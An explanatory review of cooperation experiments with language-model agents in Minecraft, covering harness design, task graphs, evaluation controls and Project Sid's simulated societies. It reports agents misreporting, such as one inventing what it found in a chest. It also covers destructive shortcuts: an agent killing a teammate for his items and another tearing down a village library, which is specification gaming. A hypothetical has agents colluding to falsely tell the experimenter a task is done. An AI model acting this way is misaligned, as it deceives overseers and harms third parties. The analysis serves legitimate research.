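# Cooperation experiments with language-model agents in Minecraft: what they show and how safely they can be run

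## How language-model agents are set up to play Minecraft together

In cooperation experiments, researchers put several AI agents in the same Minecraft world and record how they work together. Each agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) that repeatedly receives a description of its surroundings, chooses an action, and receives the result. Researchers have run such experiments since 2023, with groups ranging from two agents to a thousand. In some experiments they score the agents on a set task, while in others they give the agents a few instructions and observe what develops.

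The experiments raise the questions of how much we can learn from a group's behaviour in a game about coordination between AI systems elsewhere, and whether researchers can run these groups without causing harm outside the game. The answers depend on details of the set-up that a video of the agents playing does not show.

### The game and its appeal to researchers

The Minecraft world is made of cube-shaped blocks. Players break blocks to collect materials, craft the materials into tools and food, and place blocks to build structures. Many items require other items to be crafted first. For example, players turn logs into planks, then use planks to make sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine the stone needed for a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore, and a furnace turns the ore into iron ingots. Players grow hungry, and monsters appear at night and in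 dark caves. Players who die normally drop everything they are carrying and respawn (come back to life) at a starting point or the last bed they used. They lose time and equipment but can usually keep playing.

Minecraft appeals to researchers mainly because its tasks can involve long chains of dependent steps, where an early mistake may surface only much later, when a material turns out to be missing. The game also has no fixed route, so an experimenter can set almost any task in it. Running the game takes little computing power. Older research platforms needed a full copy of the game for every player, but *MineLand* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) replaced each copy with a single program thread and fitted 64 or more agents on an ordinary desktop computer. The language models can still be expensive, and *Collaborating Action by Action* (White, Nottingham and colleagues, 2025) left larger teams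 out of its construction tests because the fees for commercial models exceeded the budget. Every observation, command and message passes through software, so the experimenter can keep a complete log. The drawback is limited realism, and *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) lists the block-like graphics and simplified physics among the game's limitations.

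Research on Minecraft is older than language-model agents. At Microsoft, Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues (2016), in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*, released open-source software for experiments in the game, with collaboration among the intended uses. *The Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in MalmÖ (MARLÖ) Competition* (Perez-Liebana, Kramer and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 contest on that platform. Entrants used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Their agents had to play three team games in variants that the organisers kept secret until the end. *DIP-RL* (2023) describes two later developments, the 2019 release of MineRL, a large collection of recorded human play, and the 2021 BASALT contest, whose tasks were written descriptions with no reward attached. In 2023 Voyager,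 a single agent, used a language model to write its own programs for playing the game, and several of the group experiments reuse its parts. The move to language models mattered for cooperation because a language model has usually been trained on text about Minecraft's recipes before it starts playing, and it can communicate with its teammates in sentences.

### One agent's loop

Researchers call the software around the model the harness, including its instructions, tools, memory, message channels and limits. The harness begins each turn by describing the state of the game in text. In *S-Agents* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), this text covers the agent's inventory and equipment, nearby blocks, the time of day, health, hunger and coordinates. Other harnesses give less by default, and the agent has to request more, for instance with a command that lists the blocks around it.

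The model then replies with an action, either by picking a ready-made command from a list or by writing a short program. To give a teammate four oak logs, a program has to find the teammate, walk there, locate the logs in the inventory and drop four of them. MINDcraft, the platform of White and colleagues, offers all of this as one command.

The agents usually act through PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open-source JavaScript library that lets a program control a Minecraft character and read the game state as data. Mineflayer handles movement, digging, crafting, chests and combat, and it can find a block of a given type within milliseconds. The agents don't use a mouse, and in most of these experiments the models don't receive images.

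The result comes back as text and the loop starts again. In a log from White and colleagues, an agent tried to craft a mushroom stew and got back a list of the required ingredients. It searched for a brown mushroom within 64 blocks, received its coordinates, collected it and tried again, this time successfully. Harnesses also limit how long the loop runs. In *VillagerAgent* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an agent gets at most six rounds of action and observation, or 120 seconds, for each piece of work, and then writes a short assessment of how it went.

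The harness does much of what a human player would do by eye and hand. White and colleagues designed their command library this way so that programming errors would not hide the models' ability to collaborate, which they wanted to measure. A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the same model could look like a worse teammate with a poorer set of commands.

### From one agent to a group

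Each agent in a shared world starts from its own text description, which covers only part of the state of the world, a condition known as partial observability. Agents have to communicate to share what they know, and harnesses differ widely in how they allow this. MINDcraft allows conversations between only two agents at a time, so an agent in a larger team has to end one conversation before starting another. In MineLand, a chat message reaches only agents within a certain distance, but it can interrupt whatever the recipient is doing. In S-Agents, agents write to a common message pool.

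The harness also has to supply memory, because a language model retains nothing between calls. Usually it puts a running summary, written by the model itself, back into the prompt. In VillagerAgent, a central component summarises what every agent has done, merges what they can all see into one picture, and selects from it the parts that matter for the task. This removes much of the partial observability that agents in other systems would have to overcome by talking.

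The agents also need a way to divide the work. VillagerAgent uses a task graph, in which each node is a subtask and an arrow from one node to another means that the first must finish before the second begins. Subtasks that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. A central language model writes the graph and revises it as the game goes on, and a second component assigns each agent a subtask whose prerequisites are complete. The central model is told that the agents cannot communicate with each other, so it has to divide the work into independent pieces.

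In S-Agents, by contrast, the agents are meant to organise themselves. One agent leads and the others carry out its orders. These followers may talk among themselves but may not give commands. Chen and colleagues compared this tree with a chain, in which each agent hands over to the next, and with a network, in which every agent could command every other. The tree was fastest, taking 7.5 minutes to gather fifty blocks. The network was prone to loops of delegation. In one, an agent told to craft a wooden pickaxe passed the job to a second agent, which passed it on in turn. The loop stopped when Chen and colleagues gave the network's planners a stronger model, so the structure was not the only cause.

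The two designs are more alike than their labels suggest. Chen and colleagues appointed the leader and prompted it to keep every worker busy, split large jobs (fifty logs become twenty-five for each of two workers) and build foundations before walls. They report that the leader behaved like a human manager, handing out work rather than doing it, and say they got this behaviour by instructing it to assign tasks to others. Emergent behaviour here means group behaviour that the agents were not instructed to produce, so the leader's delegation does not count. The specific plan it made for a given house is a better candidate, though a modest one.

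A language model in charge of the plan can get the dependencies between subtasks wrong. In *CausalMACE*, Chai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to catch such errors using the rules of the game. For each arrow in the graph, which marks one subtask as depending on another, they replaced one rule with its opposite, for example that a player can place a block without having it, and asked the model again whether the dependency held. They did this for every rule and deleted the arrow if the answer never changed, because it then did not rest on any of the rules. With two agents, their system completed 68.8 per cent of the work on VillagerAgent's own benchmark, against 56.9 per cent for VillagerAgent. VillagerAgent's figures are identical to those in its original paper, so the two systems were probably not run afresh side by side, and other differences may account for some of the gain.

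### Two agents and a cake

Making a cake is a small example of what this setup has to let agents do together. A cake takes three buckets of milk, two sugar, one egg and three wheat. Each bucket takes three iron ingots, and all three buckets must be full when the cake is crafted, so the team needs nine ingots. Suppose one agent, the cook, has the recipe but no iron, and the other, the smith, has nine ingots but no recipe. Both succeed if there is a cake at the end, and both fail otherwise.

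The necessary exchanges have an order:

1. The cook passes on the ingredients with their quantities, including the three buckets. Until then the smith has no reason to think that iron has anything to do with a cake.
2. The smith reports the nine ingots. Until then the cook may set off to mine for iron.
3. They settle who fetches what, item by item. The natural split sends the smith to make buckets and milk a cow, while the cook gathers wheat, an egg and sugar cane (one cane makes one sugar).
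4. Each reports when its part is done, and they agree on a place to meet.
5. The smith hands over the milk, and the cook checks its inventory before it starts to craft.

A task graph of the same job would have two parallel branches that join at the crafting table. VillagerAgent's planner could write that graph, and the two agents would never need to talk to each other. Without a planner, they have to agree through conversation on who does what and in what order.

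It can go wrong at the first step if the cook mentions buckets without saying how many, and the smith makes one and spends the remaining six ingots on two pickaxes. White and colleagues recorded a similar failure. One agent had the plan for a compass, which takes four iron ingots, but its partner did not work out the number from what it was told and tried to craft the compass with two.

A team can fail a cooking task even when it has every ingredient, if its agents agree only vaguely on who fetches what. In another run from White and colleagues, three agents had to make bread, a baked potato and a cake. Andy expected Jill to provide the sugar cane, but Bob had collected it. When Andy asked Jill for it, Jill did not have it and thought that Andy did. Andy then looked for more cane but found none within 64 blocks, and the task ended with a score of zero.

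The hand-over can also fail because one side reports something that never happened. Dong and colleagues describe such a case in AgentVerse, an earlier framework whose agents discuss their plans before they act. An agent called Alice said she had already searched a chest and made up what she had found. The resulting plan had her hand her partner Bob a bucket that no one had collected. An inventory check would have exposed the error at once. More conversation would not necessarily have helped, since the false statement entered the plan through conversation.

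An agent may already know a recipe that the experimenter withholds from its prompt. The recipe for cake, for example, was very likely in the model's training text. A team may therefore succeed without the exchange of information that the experimenter meant to test.

### Coordination, cooperation and collusion

Making the cake requires coordination, which means fitting one's actions to those of others so that the joint result is good, for example by dividing work or timing a hand-over. It is also a shared-goal task, in which all agents succeed or fail together, so neither the cook nor the smith could gain by letting the other down. Cooperation is a broader term for acting for a joint benefit, including when this conflicts with an agent's own interest.

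Mob Chase, one of the games in the 2018 contest, is an intermediate case. Agents in a small meadow can corner an animal together and earn 1 point each, or leave through an exit for 0.2. If a lone chaser gets nothing, an agent that gives its partner a probability *p* of staying expects *p* points from the chase, so staying is the better choice whenever *p* is above 0.2. This requires a little confidence in the partner but no sacrifice. The cake task would need another rule to create a real conflict of interest, such as a bonus for the smith if it finishes with the most iron. Handing over nine ingots' worth of buckets would then reduce the smith's chance of the bonus, and doing it anyway would be cooperation in the demanding sense.

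Collusion is cooperation between agents that works against the people they serve or against third parties. The cook and the smith would be colluding if they agreed to tell the experimenter that the cake was ready when it was not. They would use the same skills as before: sharing information, dividing roles and keeping their accounts consistent. A high score on a shared-goal task is therefore evidence of ability, but it is little evidence of what the agents would do with that ability if their interests or instructions were different.

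### Two senses of "safely"

One safety concern is whether a run could cause harm outside the game, since the harness runs on a real computer. VillagerAgent's agents can call only functions from a fixed list, such as those for mining a block or opening a chest. In S-Agents, the harness executes JavaScript written for the agents as they play. Unless that code runs in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to keep code from affecting anything outside it, the game does not prevent it from affecting the rest of the computer.

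Running these experiments safely can also mean producing results that people can rely on. That depends largely on the control condition, a comparison run in which the experimenter removes or changes one factor. Dong and colleagues repeated two building tasks six times each with teams of one, two, four and eight agents. On the harder task, a single agent completed 35 per cent of the structure, two agents 42 per cent, four 47 per cent and eight only 30 per cent. Without the single-agent run, readers might credit the whole 47 per cent to teamwork, although one agent alone achieved about three quarters of that figure. On the easier task, teams of one, two and four all reached 100 per cent, so completion on that task does not measure cooperation.

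A score can also mislead through specification gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in a goal to meet it literally but not as intended. In Build Battle, another of the contest's games, Perez-Liebana and colleagues awarded 0.2 points for each correctly placed block and deducted 0.2 for removing one. Without that penalty, an agent could have kept earning points by placing and removing the same block.

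## AgentVerse, 2023: helpful, conforming and destructive behaviour in a small team

Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) developed *AgentVerse*, the framework in which an agent called Alice made up the contents of a chest. Chai and colleagues call it the first study of several language-model agents working together in Minecraft. A different team, also led by a Chen, developed S-Agents. Chen, Su and colleagues wanted a general method for making a group of agents solve problems together, and they tested it mainly on writing, reasoning, programming and the use of tools such as web search. In Minecraft they studied how the agents treated each other. They reported that some agents helped their teammates, one returned to the task after its teammates criticised it, and some killed a teammate or tore down a village library to get materials.

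The agents in the game ran on the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Far more capable models have replaced it, so the study is weak evidence of how current agents behave.

### A cycle of four stages

AgentVerse repeats four stages until the group reaches its goal. In the first stage, recruitment, one language model reads the goal and writes a short description of each expert the group needs. Each expert is a language model with one of these descriptions in its prompt. When Chen and colleagues asked for advice on building a hydrogen storage station in Ohio, the recruiting model described a chemical engineer, a civil engineer and an environmental scientist.

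The experts then decide together what to do. In a horizontal discussion, they contribute as equals. In a vertical one, one agent proposes a solution and the others criticise it until they agree or run out of discussion rounds. In the action stage, agents carry out the decision. Finally, a person or another language model compares the result with the goal and describes what is missing. The recruiter reads this evaluation before the next round and can change the group. In the hydrogen example, the recruiter brought in different experts for the second round.

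Outside Minecraft, Chen and colleagues compared groups with single agents and found that the benefit of a group varied a good deal. With GPT-4, a group solved 89.0 per cent of a set of programming problems, while the same cycle with only one agent in the decision stage solved 87.2 per cent. On school mathematics the group did slightly worse, with 95.2 per cent against 96.0. The gap was widest on ten tasks that each required at least two tools, of which groups completed nine and a single agent completed three. That single agent used a different method, so the number of agents was not the only difference.

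The Minecraft work has no such comparison. Chen and colleagues note that chance makes efficiency hard to judge in the game, since one agent may come across cows at once while a whole team finds none. Repeating each task many times would have reduced this problem. By the standards of two years later, the AgentVerse agents worked together poorly. On the cooking tasks of VillagerAgent's benchmark, Chai and colleagues reported that a team of two AgentVerse agents completed 29.75 per cent of the work, compared with 73.75 per cent for VillagerAgent and 79.10 per cent for their own system.

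### How the agents crafted a bookshelf

Chen and colleagues gave small teams an item to craft, such as paper, a painting, a book or a bookshelf. They left out the recruitment stage and told every agent that it was an experienced Minecraft player. The agents talked in a fixed order until they agreed on who would do what. The fixed order meant that they did not have to judge when to speak, which Chen and colleagues thought the models of the time did poorly. A separate language model then read the conversation and extracted an assignment for each agent.

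Voyager, the single-player agent that writes its own programs, carried out the assignments, with a limit of five attempts. The agents' inventories then served as feedback for the next round. Alice's conversation and her actions therefore came from separate uses of a language model, linked by the extracted assignment. This separation matters when interpreting the destructive episodes.

A bookshelf takes six planks and three books. The books take nine sheets of paper, which come from nine sugar canes, and three pieces of leather, which come from cows. In one run, Alice took on the sugar canes, Bob the planks and Charlie the leather. Only Bob finished in the first round, and it then joined Alice in looking for canes. Once they had enough, Alice proposed that all three agents look for leather. A round later, Bob had found one piece, while Charlie had been crafting other items. Alice pointed this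 out, Charlie admitted it had got sidetracked, and the team carried on until it had the bookshelf.

### Volunteering

Chen and colleagues define volunteer behaviour as actions intended to benefit others, and they describe three forms of it. One is giving assistance, as in the offer to help Charlie find leather. Their examples of the other two come from a task in which Alice and Bob had to make two sheets of paper. Alice first suggested that one of them gather sugar canes while the other waited to do the crafting. Bob proposed that both gather canes, which Chen and colleagues count as contributing time. Later, when Alice had the canes and Bob had the crafting table, Alice offered to drop the canes for Bob to pick up, which they count as contributing resources.

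All of this is useful coordination, but calling it volunteering suggests generosity, which a task with a shared goal does not require. Alice had no other use for the canes, and neither agent would have completed the task without the hand-over.

Some of this behaviour may also have come from the agents' instructions. In the experiments with tools, Chen and colleagues told the agents to coordinate efficiently, divide the work so that everyone could proceed in parallel, and give each agent a subtask. If the Minecraft agents received similar instructions, Bob was following them when it objected to a plan that left one agent idle, and its proposal does not count as emergent.

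Chen and colleagues say that the help sped up the work, but they have no run without it for comparison. Bob's final count in the bookshelf task gives some reason to doubt the claim. By that count, the team had 22 sugar canes and six pieces of leather, far more than it needed, and Alice alone was carrying enough of both. Bob still proposed that he and Charlie give their leather to Alice.

### Conformity

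Chen and colleagues use Charlie's return to the leather as their example of conformity behaviour, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour to fit the group's norms or goals. It comes from the same bookshelf run as the offer of help, so the two observations are not independent.

A simpler explanation is that Charlie might have gone back to the leather even without criticism, because the team's feedback after each round showed what was still missing. Chen and colleagues could have tested this by removing the critical messages from some runs while keeping the feedback on missing items. Charlie's apology adds little evidence that the criticism changed its behaviour, because one part of the agent produced the apology and a different part had strayed from the task.

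Conforming helps only when the group's judgement is sound. In the mathematics tests, agents running on the weaker GPT-3.5 sometimes gave up a correct answer after another agent wrongly criticised it. Chen and colleagues attribute roughly a tenth of the errors in those tests to this pattern. They did not see it in agents running on GPT-4, the model family they used in Minecraft. Still, Charlie went back to a sensible task because it accepted correction, and an agent that accepts correction so readily could also be persuaded to follow a bad plan.

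### Killing Bob and breaking the library

Chen and colleagues call the third class destructive behaviour and describe one episode of harm to an agent and one of harm to the surroundings.

In the first example, Alice and Bob had to make a painting. Alice suggested that Bob drop one piece of wool and four sticks, which Alice would pick up and use. Bob agreed, but in the action stage Alice killed Bob and collected the items that fell to the ground.

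The second episode took place while the team was trying to make three books. Alice was still struggling to kill three cows for their leather. Bob had just failed to craft the books and said it would keep trying. It then broke up a village library and took the books that dropped. In the standard game one bookshelf drops three books when broken, so Bob could have met the target by breaking just one.

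Chen and colleagues explain both acts as attempts to be more efficient. They warn that such behaviour could be dangerous outside games, especially where humans work alongside the agents.

### What teamwork did not prevent

Both acts served the team's shared goal. Alice needed Bob's wool and sticks for a painting that would have counted as a success for both of them, and Bob's books would have saved Alice from having to hunt cows. A score based only on progress towards the item would have counted both acts as contributions.

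The harness was in much the same position, because its feedback came from the agents' inventories, where three books look the same whether an agent crafted them or took them from a library. If the task was to craft the books, taking them was also specification gaming. The damage to the village would not appear in the inventories.

Criticism from teammates might not have helped either. Alice and Bob criticised Charlie for doing something useless, but breaking the library helped the team, so agents that judged each other only by progress would have had no reason to object. They might even have thought that an agent that refused to break the library and kept looking for cows was holding up the work.

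A team can therefore cooperate well internally and still harm outsiders. The villagers had no part in the conversation, and nobody had asked the agents to represent them. On a server with other players, the same would apply to the owner of a house whose bookshelves the team wanted. Better coordination would not remove this problem and could help the agents strip a village faster. Even team members were not safe, as the killing of Bob shows. Because the team shared a goal, Bob's death affected its result only through the time and equipment lost.

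### Ordinary play or a harmful tendency

These episodes are weak evidence of a general tendency. Chen and colleagues selected them as illustrations and say only that agents "occasionally" behaved in this way. They give no rates, so attacks like Alice's on Bob could have been fairly common or very rare.

Breaking blocks and fighting are also normal parts of Minecraft. The team's intended way of getting leather was to kill cows. In the standard game, villagers do not react when a player dismantles their buildings, and many players treat a village library as a quick source of books. Telling the agents that they were experienced players may have made this shortcut more likely. Unless the instructions told them to leave villages alone, breaking the library violated no rule they had received.

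The attack on Bob is harder to explain as ordinary play, since Bob had already agreed to hand over the materials. It may still have come from a fault in the harness. The part of Alice that acted worked from an extracted assignment, and its design came from a single-player agent that often treated other creatures as threats or sources of materials. When assigned to get wool and sticks from Bob, it might have written a program to attack Bob, as it would to get leather from a cow. If so, the agreement never reached the part of Alice that acted. The same fault would still be dangerous in a system with real effects, but the remedy would be to pass on the agreement, and the attack would be little evidence of how the model weighs harm to others.

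Researchers could separate these explanations by rerunning the two tasks many times with small changes. For the library, they could give some agents instructions that do not mention the village, tell others that the villagers use the library, and forbid others to damage it. If agents left the library intact when told it was in use, the original agents had probably treated it as unclaimed material. If agents destroyed it despite the ban, ordinary play would no longer fully explain the behaviour, although researchers would need to check that the ban had reached the part of the agent that writes the programs.

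Researchers could also vary how long the harmless route takes. If cows and sugar canes were next to the team and the village were far away, an agent looking for the fastest source of books should leave the library alone. If it still went to the village, there would have to be another reason, such as a habit learned from text about the game. Giving human players the same instructions would show how often people take the books, as a baseline for the agents.

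For the painting task, the most useful change would be to show the acting model the whole conversation, including Bob's promise to drop the items. If the killings stopped, the likely cause was the missing context. If they continued at a similar rate, the model would be attacking a teammate despite seeing his offer of the materials, which would be much stronger evidence of a harmful tendency than the original episode. The researchers could then look at what Alice tells the team in the next round, provided that the talking model has received a record of what happened. If she reported the killing openly, that would fit an agent that treats it as a move in the game. If she lied about where the wool came from, that would be more worrying, because Bob and the experimenter could no longer rely on what she told them.

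## Project Sid, 2024: simulated societies of up to 1,000 agents

In AgentVerse, Alice agreed to a friendly hand-over and then killed her partner, possibly because separate uses of a language model wrote her messages and chose her actions. The start-up Altera found the same mismatch between what agents said and did while building agents to play alongside people. Its solution became the basis of Project Sid, a series of Minecraft simulations with groups ranging from a handful of agents to more than 1,000. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agents took up different jobs, obeyed and amended a tax law, and spread a religion. The researchers had written the original tax law and chosen the religion, so interpreting the results means separating what they supplied from what the agents added.

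### Why a games company built a society

Altera's founder, the neuroscientist Robert Yang, left an assistant professorship at MIT in 2023 to build what he calls digital humans, machines with motives and emotions as well as intelligence. The company's first product was an agent that plays Minecraft with a person as a friend would. According to OpenAI's *Altera uses GPT‑4o to build a new area of human collaboration*, the most pressing problem was that an agent's output becomes its later input, so its decisions get worse the longer it runs. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a villager that, when asked what it is eating, answers "a bagel" although it has none. The answer goes into its memory, and it stops looking for food. In a group, other agents may believe the false statement too.

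Ahn and colleagues also argue that the ultimate measure of an agent is whether it can live and make progress within a civilisation, which they define by specialised roles, organised government and advances in fields such as science, art and commerce. Existing benchmarks covered single agents and small teams, so in Project Sid they looked for specialisation, shared rules and the spread of culture in much larger groups.

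### Saying yes and doing something else

An agent's words and actions can contradict each other when separate modules produce them. Suppose Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. The module that writes Abby's chat replies "Sure thing!", but the module that picks her actions sends her off exploring. Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he does not have. Ahn and colleagues say that such an agent lacks coherence. Yang told Mitchell (2025, *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*) that players found these broken promises extremely frustrating. Yang also said that two modules could produce different decisions from exactly the same information.

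Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a single call to the language model could produce both the reply and the action, but they think this would not scale to an agent that also has to control its gaze, face and limbs. They also wanted agents to respond quickly, so that an agent in the middle of planning could still react to a threat.

The agents' architecture, PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration), runs ten modules at the same time, each reading from and writing to a shared record of the agent's state. Reflexes run on small, fast neural networks, while modules that set goals or reflect on events take longer. A module called the cognitive controller receives selected parts of the shared record, makes the high-level decisions, and sends them to the modules that speak and act. If Abby's controller decides to give Bob the pickaxe, her reply and her movements are both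 based on that decision.

Selecting which information reaches the controller also lets the designers shape an agent's character. Ahn and colleagues note that they can make agents highly sociable by always passing social information to the controller. Yang described a similar device for keeping agents active. A number representing boredom rises over time and falls whenever a language model classifies an event as interesting. When the number crosses a threshold, the controller receives a message that the agent feels bored.

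Ahn and colleagues did not test the controller directly. Even their most reduced version of the architecture includes it, and they do not report how often agents' words and actions disagreed with and without it. The evidence that it fixed this mismatch is Yang's account of players who were delighted when an agent promised an item and then handed it over.

### Collecting items and judging moods

In the first experiment, 25 agents worked alone. They started with empty inventories, too far apart to meet, and were told to explore and gather items. After 30 minutes, they had collected an average of 17 different items each. Some had fewer than five and the best had 30 to 40, mainly because they started in different places. Agents without the action awareness module, which compares the expected result of an action with the actual one, collected fewer.

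In a four-hour run under the same conditions, 49 agents found about 320 of the game's roughly 1,000 items between them. Each agent played alone, so the total doesn't measure teamwork. It does show that the agents could play the game well enough for a simulated society to be worth trying.

Ahn and colleagues then tested whether agents could tell how others felt about them. They placed a chef with a limited supply of food among four hungry characters, whose attitudes to the chef ranged from affection to hostility. Over six runs, the chef gave more food to those it thought valued it most. The researchers had set the characters' attitudes, but the chef's task was to feed the hungry, so its favouritism may be emergent. Such favouritism is also a risk for coordination, because an agent that shares food according to how much others like it can leave the neediest without any.

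In a larger version, 50 agents with different personalities lived together for more than four hours. A language model scored each agent's likeability twice, first from its written personality and then from the other agents' notes about it. For each extra point on the first score, the second rose by about 0.37 points, compared with 0.16 in a run without the social modules. The agents had therefore picked up some of each other's traits, although the researchers had written those traits into the prompts.

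### Thirty villagers choose jobs

The jobs experiment placed 30 agents in one village for 20 minutes. All had the same personality and the same goal of surviving together and creating an efficient village. Every five to ten seconds, the harness prompted each agent for a subgoal that would serve that goal. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was also used afterwards to assign each agent a job title based on its subgoals, taken in sets of five.

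The agents took up different jobs, such as farmer, miner, guard, engineer and blacksmith, and mostly kept them. Their actions matched their jobs. For example, farmers gathered seeds and prepared land, while guards crafted fences. When Ahn and colleagues removed the social awareness module, which let agents form a picture of what the others were doing, the agents drifted between jobs and tended to choose the same ones. Ahn and colleagues ran each version three times. They also gave two further villages different common goals. The village told to become a military society had scouts and strategists, and the one told to become artistic had curators and collectors.

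The researchers shaped these roles more than the list of jobs suggests. Each agent's memory contained the locations of farmland, a pasture, a forest and a cave full of ores, which comes close to a list of possible occupations. In the prompt for choosing a subgoal, the researchers told agents to keep their current one unless they had accomplished it, so some of the roles' stability came from that instruction. They also told agents not to build or become builders. The job titles depended partly on how GPT-4o interpreted the subgoals. It labeled one agent an engineer because its subgoal was to set up an automated farm, and Ahn and colleagues say that "farmer" would have been correct too.

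The agents divided the work themselves. The prompt listed what the others were doing, and thirty agents with identical personalities and goals used the list to do different things. This is modest evidence that they took each other into account. It is unknown whether they coordinated in the full sense, because Ahn and colleagues did not measure whether the village with specialised jobs produced more food or survived better than the one without.

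### A vote on taxes

The tax experiment came closer to a conflict between private and common interest. Twenty-five agents with assigned occupations had a constitution that required them to put 20 per cent of their inventory into a community chest. Every two minutes they received a signal and had 20 seconds to make the deposit. Three other agents, the influencers, campaigned for either higher or lower taxes, and a separate agent managed the election.

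A run lasted 20 minutes and followed a fixed timetable:

1. During the first ten minutes there were five tax collections at the 20 per cent rate.
2. At five minutes, the ordinary agents and the influencers gave their opinions of the constitution.
3. At six minutes, the election manager turned these opinions into proposed amendments.
4. At seven minutes the ordinary agents voted, and the manager wrote the successful amendments into the constitution.
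5. At ten minutes all agents received the new text, and five more collections followed.

Before the constitution changed, agents paid about 20 per cent in tax, whether the influencers were campaigning for or against taxes. In a run with anti-tax influencers, the new constitution lowered the rate to between 5 and 10 per cent, and average payments fell to 9 per cent. With pro-tax influencers, payments rose. Ahn and colleagues ran each condition four times.

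Ahn and colleagues ran two control conditions. In one, the campaign and the vote went ahead but the constitution didn't change. Payments didn't change either, so the agents were evidently following the written law rather than the influencers' talk. In the other, the researchers removed several modules at once, and payments rose after the vote in both the pro-tax and the anti-tax runs. This second control is harder to interpret because they describe the reduced version in two ways. In one description the agents have no talking module, in which case the influencers could hardly have influenced anyone.

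The researchers supplied the tax, the voting system, the campaign and the new rate. Their prompt for an anti-tax influencer specified that the tax should be around 5 to 10 per cent, the figure that ended up in the constitution. Influencers also submitted opinions to the election manager, so the proposal may have reached the ballot without any ordinary agent thinking of it. The ordinary agents contributed their votes and their compliance. In several runs, an agent working as a guard also began standing by the community chests between collections.

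The experiment had no run without influencers, so it is unclear how far three campaigners can move 25 voters. GPT-4o agents might favour lower or higher taxes even when nobody campaigns, and the rise in both reduced conditions hints that they lean towards higher ones. The agents' compliance is also weak evidence of cooperation against self-interest, because nobody had told them to get rich, and losing a fifth of their possessions probably did them little harm in a 20-minute run. Yang attributes the compliance to language models treating it as common sense that one should follow a law.

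### Memes and a religion of spaghetti

The claim of 1,000 agents has the least evidence. Ahn and colleagues ran simulations of that size, but the game server could not keep up and agents sometimes became unresponsive. Their findings on culture come from a single two-and-a-half-hour run with 500 agents, about 200 of them in six towns and the rest in the countryside.

A language model generated random personalities for all the agents except 20 priests in the town of Meadowbrook. The priests belonged to the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster, a parody religion known as Pastafarianism. Their prompts described them as determined to convert as many people as possible and talented at appealing to other people's interests.

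Ahn and colleagues studied the spread of ideas by having a language model summarise the agents' goals and pick out recurring themes, or "memes". Towns produced more memes per agent than the countryside. Environmental projects were popular in Woodhaven and pranks in Clearwater. The researchers had not asked for either theme, so these are among the more open-ended results. Woodhaven's surroundings may have encouraged its environmental projects, since the agents' memories placed it in a forest. The model's list also includes the Church of the Flying Spaghetti Monster and pasta-themed gatherings, both introduced by the priests, and "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", an error in which agents relied too heavily on one material.

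Ahn and colleagues counted an agent as a direct convert to the religion once it had said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect convert if it had said only "pasta" or "spaghetti". Both counts were still rising after two hours, and the religion reached other towns as priests and converts travelled.

This measures exposure to a topic better than it measures belief. An agent that said it would never become a Pastafarian would count as a direct convert. Agents also could not lose convert status later, so the total could never fall. A run in which the priests promoted a hobby just as actively would have shown whether the spread depended on the topic being religious. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that 20 agents instructed to talk about one subject can get many others to mention it.

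### Torches for the missing villagers

The best story of spontaneous coordination comes from Yang's interview with Mitchell. During a daily run, Altera's chief technology officer, Shuying Luo, entered the game and found torches all over the ground. The team traced the torches to agents who could not find certain villagers and had reported them missing to the mayor. The mayor proposed a search party and told his son, a recent convert to Pastafarianism. The son combined the search with a religious event and persuaded others to plant torches so the lost villagers could find their way home.

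Yang called this completely emergent because the team had told the priest only to spread his religion and the mayor only to run the town. Although the team assigned these roles, the behaviour fits the definition of emergence better than most of the measured results do. No instruction mentioned torches, missing villagers or a joint event, and the plan required several agents to pass on information and act together.

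It is also a single episode, which the team noticed because it was striking. Yang said that repeated runs from the same starting point turn out "pretty different". He did not say whether the torches brought anyone home. Without knowing how often agents in trouble receive this kind of help, we cannot tell whether the episode reflects a regular ability or a lucky sequence of conversations. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about most published simulations of this kind and list Project Sid among those that impose goals or roles.

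### The claim of a self-made society

Much of the press coverage left out what the researchers had supplied. At the launch in September 2024, Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* repeated the claim that the agents were developing their own economy, culture, religion and government. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* said each agent had "total autonomy", and Tom's Hardware's *AI created a Minecraft AI village with up to 1,000 inhabitants* described the agents' jobs as a natural result of their contact with the game. OODA Loop's *These AI Minecraft characters did weirdly human stuff all on their own* repeated the statement that the agents had needed only a nudge from text prompts.

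The religion was a parody created by humans, and twenty agents were instructed to preach it. The researchers wrote the constitution, timetable and election manager that made up the government. Ahn and colleagues report no measurements of trade or prices for the economy. The agents' general friendliness was also partly prompted. Yang told Mitchell that "we essentially prompt them to be pro-social" and that telling a model it is human already does much to make it pro-social. This problem is common in the field. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 simulated societies and found that about half of the prompts constrained the agents in ways that fixed the outcome in advance.

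Ahn and colleagues can argue that their prompts do not explain everything, because behaviour changed when they removed modules and left the rest of the setting in place. Villagers without social awareness had the same goal and the same map of farms and caves, yet they did not take on lasting jobs. Similarly, the same influencers had no effect on tax payments when the constitution was frozen. Agents that were only acting out their character descriptions should have behaved the same way in both conditions.

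This is a good reply to the charge that the researchers scripted the results line by line, but a weaker one to the charge that they designed them, because the social module is itself a set of prompts describing to each agent what the others are doing. Agents without the module do not divide the work, but that leaves open how well they use the information when they have it. Researchers could test this by keeping the module and giving each agent a false report of the others' activities. If agents were fitting their work to that of their neighbours, they would crowd into the jobs listed as vacant. If they spread out just as before, the variety would have some other source. The reply also does not cover the memes and the religion, because they had no control run.

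### Polite loops and agents that ran away

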